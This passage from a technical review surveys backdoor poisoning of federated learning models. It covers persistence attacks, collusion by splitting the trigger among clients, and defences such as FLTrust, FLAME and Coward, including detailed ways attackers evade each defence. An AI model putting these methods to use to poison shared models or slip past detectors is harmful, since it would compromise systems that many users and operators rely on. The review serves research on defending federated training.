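Later tests found that how well clipping worked depended on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment, and the backdoor had a success rate of about 88% without a defence. Clipping at 5 with added noise cut this to 16%. On Reddit text, however, clipping at 10 left three backdoors with success rates of 60% to 70%. On tweets, clipping at 15 left a success rate of about 43%, or 35% with noise. These thresholds aren't directly comparable,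 because honest updates differ in size from task to task. Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack also got past clipping. Sun and colleagues had expected better attacks and suggested that an attacker who knew he would get several turns could plan for them.

### Why a backdoor fades

After the attacker leaves, honest clients keep adjusting the parameters he changed. Suppose he raised one weight by 0.20, and the trigger works only while at least 0.10 of that increase remains. If honest training removes 5% of the remaining increase each round, the backdoor fails after 14 rounds. If it removes 0.5%, the backdoor fails after 139. Real networks have millions of interacting weights, but the example shows two ways to make a backdoor last. The attacker can change weights that honest training rarely adjusts, or make honest training push the weights in a direction that preserves the backdoor.

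In the tests that follow, a backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds after the last malicious update for which its success rate stays above 50%, though the exact definitions differ slightly. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) count up to the last round above the threshold, so the lifespan includes any earlier rounds in which the success rate dropped below 50% before recovering.

In *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), the attacker avoids changing the parameters that honest updates are likely to change most. Most of the change in an average honest update is concentrated in a small share of the parameters, and the attacker uses the server's previous update to predict which ones those will be. Excluding about the top 1% was enough. The rest of the attack stays the same.

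The main experiments simulated 8,000 Reddit users. Ten took part in each round, and the server clipped updates. The attack lasted 40 to 150 rounds, with one attacker in each. The backdoor made the model complete a sentence about a group of people with an insult. The table gives the backdoor's lifespan in rounds.

| Test | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
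| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |

Neurotoxin helped most when the trigger was a single common word, because honest clients' training would otherwise soon overwrite the backdoor. In the test with 100 clients per round, 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious. Added noise hurt Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack. In one test, it cut the backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 with Neurotoxin and from 17 to 13 with the ordinary attack. Honest clients change the parameters Neurotoxin uses very little, so noise affects those parameters more.

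In **Anticipate**, an attack from *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the attacker simulates the honest training that will follow a malicious update. The attacker uses their own clean data to imitate other clients for several rounds, nine in the CIFAR-10 tests, and adjusts the update until the backdoor works after each simulated round. In one test, the attacker supplied 100 of about 20,000 updates, at random points in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary attack. The method is designed for servers whose only defence is clipping updates, and Wen and colleagues confirmed that it did not break other defences.

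In Chameleon, Dai and Li explained that how quickly a backdoor fades depends on the images honest clients hold. If an attacker wants green cars labelled "dog", images of other cars (the original class) weaken the backdoor because they resemble green cars but are labelled "car". Images of real dogs (the target class) strengthen it by reinforcing the features that the model associates with "dog". To test this idea, Dai and Li planted a backdoor and then removed one class of images from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without the original class and faded sooner without the target class. Removing any other class made little difference.

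Chameleon plants a backdoor in two stages. The attacker first trains the layers that extract features, so that the network represents the poisoned images much like the target class and unlike their original class. He then freezes those layers and trains the final classifier. On CIFAR-10, the striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds, compared with at most 283 for the other attacks, and the racing-stripe backdoor lasted 264, compared with at most 70.

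Dai and Li also re-tested the earlier methods. The next table shows lifespans on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The attacker wanted the model to label photographs of bicycles against a black background as "castle". The server clipped updates in every test.

| Additional defence | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin | Anticipate | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 112 | 229 | 661 |
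| Krum | 57 | 53 | failed | 72 |
| FLAME | 17 | 30 | failed | 102 |

Here Neurotoxin did slightly worse than the attack it was meant to improve, except against FLAME. On CIFAR-10 with a deeper network, it kept a backdoor above 40% for only seven rounds, compared with 13 for the ordinary attack. This may be because Neurotoxin suits language models better. In the Reddit model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and a client updated only the words in its own posts, which left many weights undisturbed. The weights of an image network are not divided in this way.

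The results for Chameleon come from its inventors, who had more reason to tune their own attack than the rival ones. Chameleon's lead also depended on conditions, and Krum almost eliminated it. When clients' data were more uneven, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 261 rounds and Neurotoxin's 230.

**A3FL and IBA.** *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the trigger instead of using a fixed one. A trigger tuned only to the attacker's local model works less well on the shared model and loses its effect once the attacker leaves training. In A3FL, the attacker simulates a shared model trained to unlearn the trigger, then adjusts the trigger until it works on that model too. In IBA (Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a trained generator produces a faint trigger pattern for each image, and the attacker, as in Neurotoxin, concentrates his changes on the parameters that ordinary training is least likely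 to update.

Learned triggers make persistence harder to measure. Some of these triggers also fool a model that has no backdoor, as adversarial examples do, and further honest training may not remove the model's vulnerability to them. A high success rate long after the attack is therefore convincing evidence of a lasting backdoor only if the same trigger fails on a model that was never attacked.

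### Single clients and semantic triggers since 2025

Recent work tries to plant a lasting backdoor with fewer malicious clients and less conspicuous triggers. DOPA, published in 2025, is designed for a single malicious client. The attacker simulates several ways that different clients might train the model and looks for one trigger that works across all of them. DOPA extends the idea behind Anticipate and A3FL, which also prepare for honest training that the attacker cannot observe.

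*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* describes two weaknesses of lone attackers. One client must use more poisoned data than each member of a group would, which makes the client easier to detect, and its backdoor may gradually vanish as honest training continues.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) proposes a semantics-aware attack as an alternative to the small patch that many experiments place in the corner of an image. Some of the first triggers researchers tried were also natural features of a scene, such as green cars and striped walls. The weakness of these triggers is that they often resemble something in honest clients' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected this was why green cars made a less durable backdoor than striped walls. Backdoors triggered by common phrases also tended to fade sooner than those triggered by unusual ones.

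The choice of semantic trigger can affect how long a backdoor lasts as much as the choice of attack. With Chameleon, the striped-wall backdoor lasted about four times as long as the racing-stripe one. On either trigger, Chameleon's backdoor also lasted roughly four times as long as its best rival's. Dai and Li attribute the difference between the triggers to the racing stripes, which vary in colour and position from car to car, while the walls look much alike. An attack tested on one convenient trigger may therefore do much worse on another.

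### Conditions the simulations hold fixed

The studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. The last column shows the share of all updates that are malicious, over the whole run unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Data | Clients | Malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Clothing pictures | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Sun and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 1 in 30 or 1 in 300 |
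| Zhang and colleagues (Neurotoxin) | Reddit posts | 8,000 | 1 in 550 or 1 in 2,000 |
| Wen and colleagues | Photographs, posts, tweets | 100 to 2,000 | About 1 in 200 in the random-turn test |
| Dai and Li | Photographs, handwriting | 100 | 1 in 10 during the attack |

The smallest share of malicious clients in these experiments, 1 in 2,000, is still five times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. In a federation of ten companies, though, one dishonest member is enough to make the share 1 in 10. Chameleon's backdoors lasted 1,106 and 264 rounds on CIFAR-10 after attacks of 230 consecutive rounds, with exactly one malicious client among the ten selected each round. If the ten had been selected at random from 100 clients, ten of them malicious, about a third of those rounds would have had no malicious client.

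The experiments also use a narrow range of datasets. CIFAR-10's images don't come from separate clients, so researchers use a formula to divide them among simulated ones. Dai and Li found that changing how unevenly the images were divided could cut the time a Chameleon backdoor lasted from 661 rounds to 261. Reddit posts and handwritten digits come from real people, but the models trained on them were small. The simulations also usually began the attack late, at round 1,800 in most of the Chameleon tests, when honest updates are small and backdoors last longer.

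Most of the persistence experiments also include at most one attacker per round. They show how long one client's backdoor can last, but they can't separate the benefit of coordination from the benefit of attacking in more rounds.

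## Experiments on what collusion adds to a backdoor

An attacker who controls several clients can split a backdoor's trigger between them, so that each client trains on only part of it. This is called a distributed backdoor attack, or DBA. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) reported in *DBA* that it produced stronger, longer-lasting and stealthier backdoors than a lone attacker could plant. Many later attacks extend DBA, and researchers often use it to test new defences. Lian and colleagues have since found that most of its advantage comes from having more attackers and little from splitting the trigger.

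### A trigger in four pieces

In DBA's image tests, the trigger was four short white bars arranged two by two in the top left corner. Each of four malicious clients added one bar to some of its training images and relabelled them as the attacker's chosen class, for instance "bird". Xie and colleagues then added all four bars to test images from other classes and measured how many the shared model assigned to the attacker's class. They also tested the attack on loan records, with a trigger of six altered fields split among three attackers.

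The attack had two versions. In the repeated version, all the malicious clients took part in every round. In the one-time version, each malicious client sent a single update, scaled up as in model replacement. The clients had to send these updates in different rounds, because several in one round pushed the model too far and ruined its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The repeated attack succeeded more often than a lone attacker on all four datasets, and the one-time attack lasted longer than a lone attacker's. On handwritten digits, the one-time attack's backdoor still worked 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the lone attacker's. The evidence for stealth came mainly from tests against two defences, a geometric-median rule and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates keep resembling one another. Against FoolsGold on handwritten digits, DBA reached a 92%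 success rate by round 30, while the lone attacker reached 3%.

These comparisons matched the number of altered pixels but not the number of attackers. DBA used four malicious clients and the alternative used one, so DBA also sent more malicious updates. On digits, FoolsGold gave each DBA client about the same weight as the lone attacker, so the four together had about four times as much influence. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it gave three of the four much less weight than the lone attacker, but the four clients' combined weight was still more than twice the lone attacker's. DBA updates were also closer to the geometric median than the lone attacker's. This could mean that they were less conspicuous, but four attackers also pull the median towards themselves more than one does.

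In an appendix, Xie and colleagues gave the lone attacker as many turns as the DBA clients had between them, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples per turn. When they did this by reducing the poisoned share of each training batch, DBA did better on loans and digits, but the lone attacker did better on both sets of photographs. When they gave the lone attacker only a fraction of the data per turn, DBA's backdoor lasted longer on all three image datasets. They considered the comparison not entirely fair, because the lone attacker got several turns while each DBA client got only one. However, testing whether splitting the trigger helps requires an equal number of turns.

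### Overlapping pieces

DBA is vulnerable to absent clients, because a bar never enters training if the server never selects the client that holds it. Two later attacks, SSRDBA and FCBA, give clients overlapping pieces of the trigger, so that other clients can supply the pieces an absent client holds.

SSRDBA uses an idea from secret sharing, a way to divide a secret so that a large enough group can reconstruct it. Suppose four clients hold pieces 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1 of a trigger. If the attack loses any one client, the other three still hold the whole trigger. FCBA uses every combination of the four pieces except none and all, and gives each of these 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations to a different client.

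According to Lian and colleagues, FCBA's inventors reported success rates of 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs after 120 rounds of honest training. But FCBA needs 14 malicious clients and DBA needs four, so comparing them has the same problem as the original comparison between DBA and a lone attacker.

### The missing comparison

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors. None compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers, and twelve did not report what happened to the backdoor during a period of purely honest training. They also examined 15 papers that used DBA to test their own attacks or defences. Eight did not report whether the DBA clients took part in every round or only when the server selected them.

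To fill the gap, Lian and colleagues ran 875 simulations. In the main tests, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. The malicious clients did not enlarge their updates. During the attack, a lone attacker would send 20 updates on average, and four attackers would send 80 in total. Each test compared attacks using the same clients, data and sequence of selections. The table shows average attack success rates for a CIFAR-10 classifier when the bars were close together, as in the original DBA.

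| Malicious clients | Each trains on | At the end of the attack | 100 honest rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole trigger | 52% | 17% |
| 4 | Whole trigger | 87% | 53% |
| 4 | One piece | 86% | 44% |
| 4 | Two overlapping pieces | 88% | 57% |

Adding three attackers raised the backdoor's success rate by about 35 points. Splitting the trigger among the four attackers made almost no difference at first but later lowered the success rate by about ten points. Giving them overlapping pieces avoided this loss, although each poisoned image contained only half of the trigger.

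Results were similar on other datasets and networks. Adding attackers increased the success rate in every repetition of every test, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The smallest average gain was on handwritten digits, where a lone attacker already did well, and the largest was with 14 attackers on pictures of clothing. When the researchers tuned both attacks equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

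That range leaves out some much larger losses, of up to about 63 points, on small image networks. The researchers chose how many passes each malicious client made over its data by testing clients that used the whole trigger. Two passes were enough for those clients, but the split attack often failed to plant a backdoor with so few. With six passes, it did slightly better than the whole trigger on average. An attacker who splits the trigger may therefore need to train longer on each device.

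Lian and colleagues also repeated DBA's one-time attack on CIFAR-10, with enlarged updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, attackers using the split trigger scored 8.5 points higher than a lone attacker who sent one malicious update, which reproduces the original advantage. Four attackers who each used the whole trigger scored 22.8 points higher than that lone attacker. A lone attacker who sent four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of those four. DBA's advantage in this setting therefore came from sending four malicious updates instead of one, whether from one client or several.

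FCBA's advantage over a lone attacker also comes mostly from having 14 attackers. On CIFAR-10, 14 attackers who all used the whole trigger beat a lone attacker by 49 points at the end of the attack and by 58 points after 100 rounds with only honest participants. Giving each attacker a different combination of trigger pieces added another 1 and 9 points, respectively.

Extra attackers may help less in larger federations. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) simulated 5,600 clients training a model to classify short texts by sentiment. Raising the share of malicious clients from 0.1% to 1% made only a modest difference to ordinary data poisoning and model replacement.

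### What a model learns from the pieces

Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. Xie and colleagues found that the whole trigger worked better than any single piece, even though no client had trained on the whole trigger. In one example, no single bar of the four-bar trigger changed the model's answer for a handwritten 4, but all four together made it answer 2. This suggests that the model had learned to respond to the combination.

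Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the trigger's four pieces and found that the pieces were usually effective on their own and that no model needed all four. The best single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate in models trained on separate pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A single piece reached a success rate of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on separate pieces and in none of the 60 trained on the whole trigger.

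A split attack therefore plants several triggers that each partly work, so the attacker can later use a smaller and less visible mark than the full pattern. A defender who confirms that the full pattern no longer works would also have to check each piece, and none of the 15 papers that used DBA did so.

### Pieces in the corners

The effect of splitting the trigger also depends on where the attackers put the pieces. The table shows how much better or worse the split trigger did than the whole trigger on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds, with four attackers in both cases.

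| Position of the bars | Difference from splitting |
|---|---|
| Close together, as in DBA | −9.6 points |
| Eight pixels apart | +3.8 points |
| In the four corners of the image | +16.6 points |

Moving the bars to the corners hardly changed the whole trigger's success rate, but it raised the split trigger's by 28.5 points. Corner pieces also beat the whole trigger with a second network on CIFAR-10, on grey versions of the same photographs and on traffic signs, though the gain on traffic signs was under 3 points. Corner pieces did far worse on two small networks, and the researchers did not repeat those tests with more local training.

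Two other studies found that corner pieces worked badly. Xie and colleagues saw low success rates on all three of their image datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ADCA*, found a marked drop in a different kind of federated training. Both papers give much the same explanation: the networks process small neighbourhoods of an image and cannot connect marks that are far apart.

The results of Lian and colleagues suggest why this need not matter. If each piece works as a trigger by itself, the network doesn't have to connect them. The schedule of malicious updates may explain part of the disagreement on CIFAR-10. In the older test, each attacker sent one enlarged update, whereas in the newer one the four attackers sent about 80 ordinary updates in total, which gave the model more chances to learn each piece. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the schedule.

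### Defences and repairs

Lian and colleagues found that defences on CIFAR-10 let less of a split attack through than an unsplit one, the reverse of what would be expected if splitting made updates stealthier. They tested four defences, including FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data. The bars in their chart were close together. The table gives the attack success rate at the end of the attack.

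| Defence | Whole trigger | One piece each | Overlapping pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| FLTrust | 21% | 7% | 10% |
| FLAME | 28% | 9% | 18% |
| Clipping with noise | 71% | 61% | 71% |

Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME each accepted a smaller share of updates from attackers who each used one piece of the trigger than from attackers who used the whole trigger. On handwritten digits and clothing pictures, these three defences kept the success rate of every version of the attack below 3%.

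This weakens the claim that splitting hides an attack, but it doesn't test the original result directly, because Lian and colleagues did not run the geometric-median rule or FoolsGold, the two defences that DBA had evaded. They also did not test corner pieces, the most effective version of the split trigger, against the four defences in the table.

They did test corner pieces against methods that repair a finished model, with only 100 clean images available to the server. Further training on those images left the backdoors in place, and so did fine-pruning, which first removes units that clean images hardly activate. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, cut success rates to between 12% and 58%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

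Neural Cleanse also weakened the individual pieces, and no model kept an effective piece after losing the full trigger. But the corner pieces were hard to remove. After the repair, the split trigger still worked 58% of the time, compared with 35% for a whole trigger in the same position, a lead that had been only 7 points before the repair. The split trigger stayed ahead in all five repetitions, by 13 to 48 points.

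### How far these results reach

Five repetitions are too few for a standard sign test to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even if all five point in the same direction, the probability of such agreement by chance alone is 0.0625. The gain from extra attackers is still convincing because it appeared in every test and was often large. The effect of splitting is less certain because it was smaller and changed direction with the position of the pieces.

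Lian and colleagues added 365 of the 875 simulations after they knew the main results, and they call these exploratory. They include all the tests with separated pieces, the repeat of DBA's one-time attack, the repairs and the 14-attacker experiments. The researchers also reran the CIFAR-10 defence tests after finding an error in their code. Moving the pieces to the corners changed both the distance between them and their place in the image, so either could have caused the gain.

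All the experiments used small image patches as triggers, and all but the defence tests used plain FedAvg. The results may not apply to natural triggers such as racing stripes, or to trigger words in text. The experiments tested only one kind of collusion, in which attackers agree beforehand who trains on what and then work separately.

### Colluders who share more than a plan

Lian and colleagues did not test attacks in which colluders adjust a trigger together, aim for the same infected model, or coordinate their updates during training. Most of these attacks use one whole trigger, so the findings about splitting a trigger don't show whether this kind of coordination helps.

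**A jointly optimised trigger.** In CerP and its extended version, CoBA, the colluders adjust a common trigger along with their local models. Penalties keep each malicious model close to normal and discourage the models from resembling one another. Lian and colleagues cite a reported success rate for CoBA above 60% after 100 honest rounds, with the attacker controlling 20% of clients, which is a large share. Measuring the benefit of joint optimisation would require a comparison with the same clients working independently.

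**A shared infected model.** In CollaPois, Lai and colleagues have the attacker pool the data of all the compromised clients and train one backdoored model, X. Every compromised client receives a copy. Whenever the server selects one of them, it sends an update that points from the current shared model w towards X:

Δ = ψ · (X − w)

Here ψ is a random number between 0 and 1, which makes the updates less uniform. The clients don't have to communicate again, because each can use X to determine where to push.

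The attack exploits differences in honest clients' data. These differences make the honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the malicious updates all point towards X. Suppose the honest updates cancel completely, 2% of the clients in each round are malicious, and ψ averages 0.5. With a server learning rate of 1, the model moves 1% of the remaining distance to X each round and is halfway there after 69 rounds.

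However, once the model moves away from the parameters that suit honest clients on average, their updates begin to point back. In a simplified formula from Lai and colleagues, every client pulls the model equally hard towards its own preferred parameters, so 0.5% of clients could move the final model only 0.5% of the way from the honest average to X. For the attack to work with so few clients, some parameter changes must plant the backdoor without meeting much resistance from honest training.

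The experiments suggest that such changes exist. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest clients, even when the server used robust training methods. The 70% figure covers only those clients, so the average across the federation may be much lower. Lai and colleagues measured success for each client because some of their tests let clients adapt the shared model to their own data, and an average can hide a badly affected minority. Clients whose data resembled the attackers' were at greater risk. In the federation of 5,600 clients, 0.5% is 28 devices. That share is small by the standards of this research, but it is 50 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones.

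**Smaller updates with the same sum.** Colluders can also hide a large change by dividing it more evenly among themselves. Suppose two of them want to change a pair of parameters by (+3, +2) and (+1, −2). These updates have lengths of 3.6 and 2.2, and their sum is (+4, 0). If the first colluder adds (−1, −2) and the second adds (+1, +2), both send (+2, 0), which has a length of 2.0. The sum is unchanged, so a plain average moves the model exactly as before, but a filter that looks for long updates is less likely to flag them.

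In practice, the colluders would have to avoid sending identical updates, because a similarity check could catch them. Lian and colleagues describe an attack of this kind for networks of connected devices, in which a malicious coordinator exchanges information with the clients every round. The updates can only shrink so far, because their lengths must add up to at least the length of their sum. That length is 4 in the example, so two colluders cannot both send updates shorter than 2, but four could each send one of length 1. Clipping still limits the group's total effect in a round. Checks on the combined update might also catch the attack, but Lian and colleagues found that researchers had hardly tested them.

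**Learned coordination.** ADCA combines a split trigger with continual sharing among the attackers. It targets federated self-supervised learning, in which clients use unlabelled images to train an encoder that turns each image into a list of features. Someone later trains a classifier on those features. Before each round, the malicious clients merge their models and start from the result instead of the server's model, which is meant to stop honest updates from diluting the backdoor. An attention mechanism compares the attackers' models and calculates how much weight to give each one in the merge.

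Wang and colleagues simulated 25 clients, five of them malicious, with ten taking part in each round. Across six pairs of datasets, ADCA reached success rates of 86% to 97%, compared with 56% to 65% for DBA. FLAME and FLTrust hardly affected ADCA. EmInspector, a defence designed for this kind of training, reduced its success rate to between 45% and 51%, so the paper's conclusion that existing defences are ineffective is too strong. BadEncoder, an attack with a whole trigger, did better than DBA on all six pairs, contrary to the paper's claim that split triggers beat whole ones.

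To see which part of ADCA mattered, Wang and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. The full attack succeeded 96% of the time. According to their table, this fell to 70% without model sharing and to 87% without the split trigger. Their text swaps these two numbers. The table is more plausible, because DBA, which splits the trigger without sharing models, also did much worse than ADCA in the main tests. If the table is right, sharing models contributed more to the attack's success than splitting the trigger.

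## Tests and re-tests of defences in federated learning

Krum, the median and clipping use only the size of an update and its distance from the others in the same round, so colluders who keep their updates within the spread of the honest ones can get past them. Other defences use more evidence, such as a client's earlier updates, trusted data, or a task that the server has hidden in the model. Each assumes something about how malicious clients behave, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

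### Similarity between clients: FoolsGold

FoolsGold assumes that clients run by one attacker send unusually similar updates because they share a goal. The server adds up each client's updates over all the rounds the client has joined. It then compares every pair of totals by cosine similarity, using the parameters of the model's output layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for updates at right angles. Before a final rescaling, a client's weight in the average is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client.

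Suppose two Sybil identities have a similarity of 0.98, so each gets a weight of 0.02. An honest client with a similarity of 0.49 to one of them would get a weight of only 0.51. A "pardoning" step corrects this by multiplying the honest client's similarity by 0.49/0.98, which is its highest similarity divided by the Sybil's. This halves the similarity to 0.245 and raises the weight to 0.755.

Colluders can evade FoolsGold by making their updates differ. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious. It caught every attacker when they all planted the same backdoor and when they used a split trigger, but only 37.5% of them when they planted different backdoors. It also wrongly flagged between a third and a half of honest clients in these tests.

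FoolsGold looks for participants whose updates resemble each other, so it can miss an attacker who works alone. On CIFAR-100, it never flagged a lone attacker or any other participant. It would also have little history to compare in a federation of phones, where most devices take part only once.

### Agreement with trusted data: FLTrust

In FLTrust, the server has a small clean dataset and computes its own update g₀ from it each round. It gives client i a trust score based on the angle θᵢ between the client's update and g₀:

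Sᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

An update that points away from the server's gets a score of zero. The server then shrinks or stretches every client's update to the length of g₀. If uᵢ is client i's update scaled to length 1, the combined update is

|g₀| · (S₁u₁ + S₂u₂ + … + Sₘuₘ) / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ)

Enlarging an update therefore gains an attacker nothing, and the rule doesn't require an honest majority.

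Colluders could also exploit the formula. Suppose the backdoor requires a change at right angles to g₀. An update that makes only this change scores zero, but one that points halfway between g₀ and the backdoor direction scores 0.71. If two of ten clients send such an update and the eight honest ones score 1, the model moves towards the backdoor by about 11% of the length of g₀ each round. If the honest clients score only 0.2 because their data differ from the server's, this rises to 33%. Uneven data can therefore increase the colluders' influence even when the server's reference is clean.

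In the tests described earlier, FLTrust limited attacks that used simple patch triggers but hardly affected ADCA. Dao and colleagues consider FLTrust's need for clean data unrealistic, because federated learning is meant for data that the server cannot collect. A company's staff might be able to produce a small clean dataset, but it could fail to represent the unusual users whose updates most need a fair comparison.

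### Clustering, clipping and noise: FLAME

In FLAME, the server first groups updates by direction and keeps the main group. It then shortens any update that exceeds the median length, so the limit tightens as honest updates shrink during training. Finally, it adds random noise in proportion to that median. The noise only has to mask what the first two steps miss, so FLAME can use less of it than a defence that relies on noise alone.

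Attackers can evade FLAME's grouping step by limiting how much their training changes the model. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client and only mildly uneven data. FLAME detected 99% of the malicious updates when the attacker used a visible patch and the same learning rate as honest clients. It detected 30.5% when the attacker halved the learning rate and blended a faint trigger into the image, and 12% when the attacker also kept the update within a fixed distance of the current model. If half the clients are malicious, the largest group may be the attackers' own. With that share of malicious clients, FLAME detected 21.5% of attackers who shared a backdoor and wrongly flagged 57% of honest clients.

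McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, automate the attacker's choice between strength and stealth. The attacker doesn't know the server's rule, but can see from the next shared model whether the last malicious update had any effect. He trains several small reference models on his own data, some with the backdoor and some without, and uses their outputs to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. He then runs images with the trigger through the shared model, and the classifier estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the model has absorbed the backdoor. He makes the next update more like an honest one if the estimate is low, and pushes the backdoor harder if it is high.

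McGaughey and colleagues report that this raised attack success rates by an average of 47% across nine robust aggregation rules and two datasets. The attack depends on regular feedback, which a bank would get by taking part in every round. A phone that takes part only once would need to belong to a large group of colluders who passed on what they learned.

### Inspecting submitted models: DeepSight

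DeepSight looks for signs of what data a client trained on. Training mostly on images relabelled "bird" changes fewer of the model's output units than training on pictures of many classes. The server counts the output units that changed substantially in each model and marks a model as suspicious if its count is low compared with the median. It also groups the models by the direction of their updates and by how differently they score the same inputs, then excludes any group that contains many suspicious models. The grouping protects an honest client with only a few classes if its model resembles those of other honest clients.

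Attackers can respond to DeepSight by poisoning fewer images, so that their data look varied. Li and colleagues found DeepSight nearly useless against a lone attacker on CIFAR-10. With mildly uneven data, it flagged 74% of malicious updates but also 60% of honest ones. A more elaborate attack, 3DFed, limits how far malicious updates stray, masks them with noise and submits decoy models to mislead the server. However, Dao and colleagues found mistakes in 3DFed's published code that made its version of DeepSight much worse at detecting attacks, so 3DFed's reported success against DeepSight may be overstated.

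### Planted tasks: BackdoorIndicator and Coward

Some defences change the model before sending it out and check how each client's training affects the change. In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the model on unrelated images with random labels, for instance handwritten letters labelled as animals and vehicles. Honest training is expected to erase these labels from the model. Planting a backdoor for "bird" should preserve the "bird" labels, because the model treats both the trigger and the unrelated images as unfamiliar inputs that belong to that class. The server flags a client if its model still gives the assigned label to more than 95% of the unrelated images in any class.

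BackdoorIndicator can wrongly flag honest clients, because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to one class with high confidence. An honest client's model may classify nearly every handwritten letter as a bird even though it has no backdoor. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator caught 93% to 97.5% of malicious updates but also flagged 23% to 31% of honest ones.

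Coward reverses the test. Li and colleagues found that a new backdoor tends to erase an older one aimed at a different class. The server therefore plants a harmless backdoor of its own, called a watermark, and flags clients whose training erases it:

1. The server takes 1,000 unrelated images and gives each kind a fixed label.
2. It adds a subtle distortion to some of them and trains the model to label the distorted images as class 8.
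3. After local training, it excludes every client whose model recognises fewer than 5% of the distorted images as class 8.

If an honest model tends to put unfamiliar images in one class, this no longer counts against the client unless it overrides the watermark. Coward's inventors report that it caught 99% of malicious updates in the same tests and flagged 4% to 10% of honest ones.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who planted a similar watermark to replace the one he was erasing. He had to guess its class, and did so anew each round. This reduced the share of malicious updates that Coward caught to 62.5%, but the backdoor's success rate in the shared model was only 22.9%, compared with 91.2% without a defence. The extra watermark interfered with the attacker's own backdoor, lowering its success rate in his local model from 98.9% to 73.9%.

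Two better strategies seem possible. The attacker receives the watermarked model, so he could search it for the watermark instead of guessing. He could also aim his backdoor at the watermark's class, since backdoors aimed at the same class tend to coexist, an effect BackdoorIndicator relies on. By default, the attacker's backdoor targeted class 0 and the watermark targeted class 8. The server could make either strategy harder by changing the watermark's class at random.

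### Reconstructing the trigger: Neural Cleanse and FLIP

For each class in a trained model, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If nine of ten classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and "bird" needs only 9 pixels, the small patch is probably close to the attacker's trigger. The defender adds this patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them to ignore it.

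This works best if the trigger is small and always looks the same. A racing stripe varies from car to car, so no single patch reproduces it. Splitting the trigger across the corners of the image can also help it survive, as in the repair tests described earlier.

The server in federated learning usually has no clean images it can use to search for triggers, so FLIP has the clients do the search. Each honest client reconstructs likely triggers from the shared model, adds them to some of its own images and trains on those images with their correct labels. The server doesn't need to inspect anyone's update. Malicious clients can skip this step, and honest clients have to do more computing. Attackers can also use A3FL against FLIP, which prepares the trigger to withstand this kind of unlearning.

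### BackFed: the same attack against every rule

Researchers usually choose the attacks they test their own defences against. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to test many attacks and defences under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server chose ten clients at random each round. Each defence first ran for 300 rounds without attackers so that the model could adjust to it. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 honest rounds. Attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 training images and did not scale up their updates.

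The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The fixed trigger was a 5×5-pixel patch. A3FL and IBA use triggers that the attacker optimises against the model.

| Rule | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| Clipping | 49% | 90% | 100% |
| Median | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 81% | 99% | 100% |
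| Trimmed mean | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 32% | 100% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11% | 65% | 61% |

The median and trimmed mean did not stop repeated attacks, because the malicious updates were not extreme enough to be trimmed. Results varied by dataset. On handwriting from 3,550 writers, the median cut the success rate of the fixed-patch attack from 65% to 26%, while the trimmed mean raised it to 86%.

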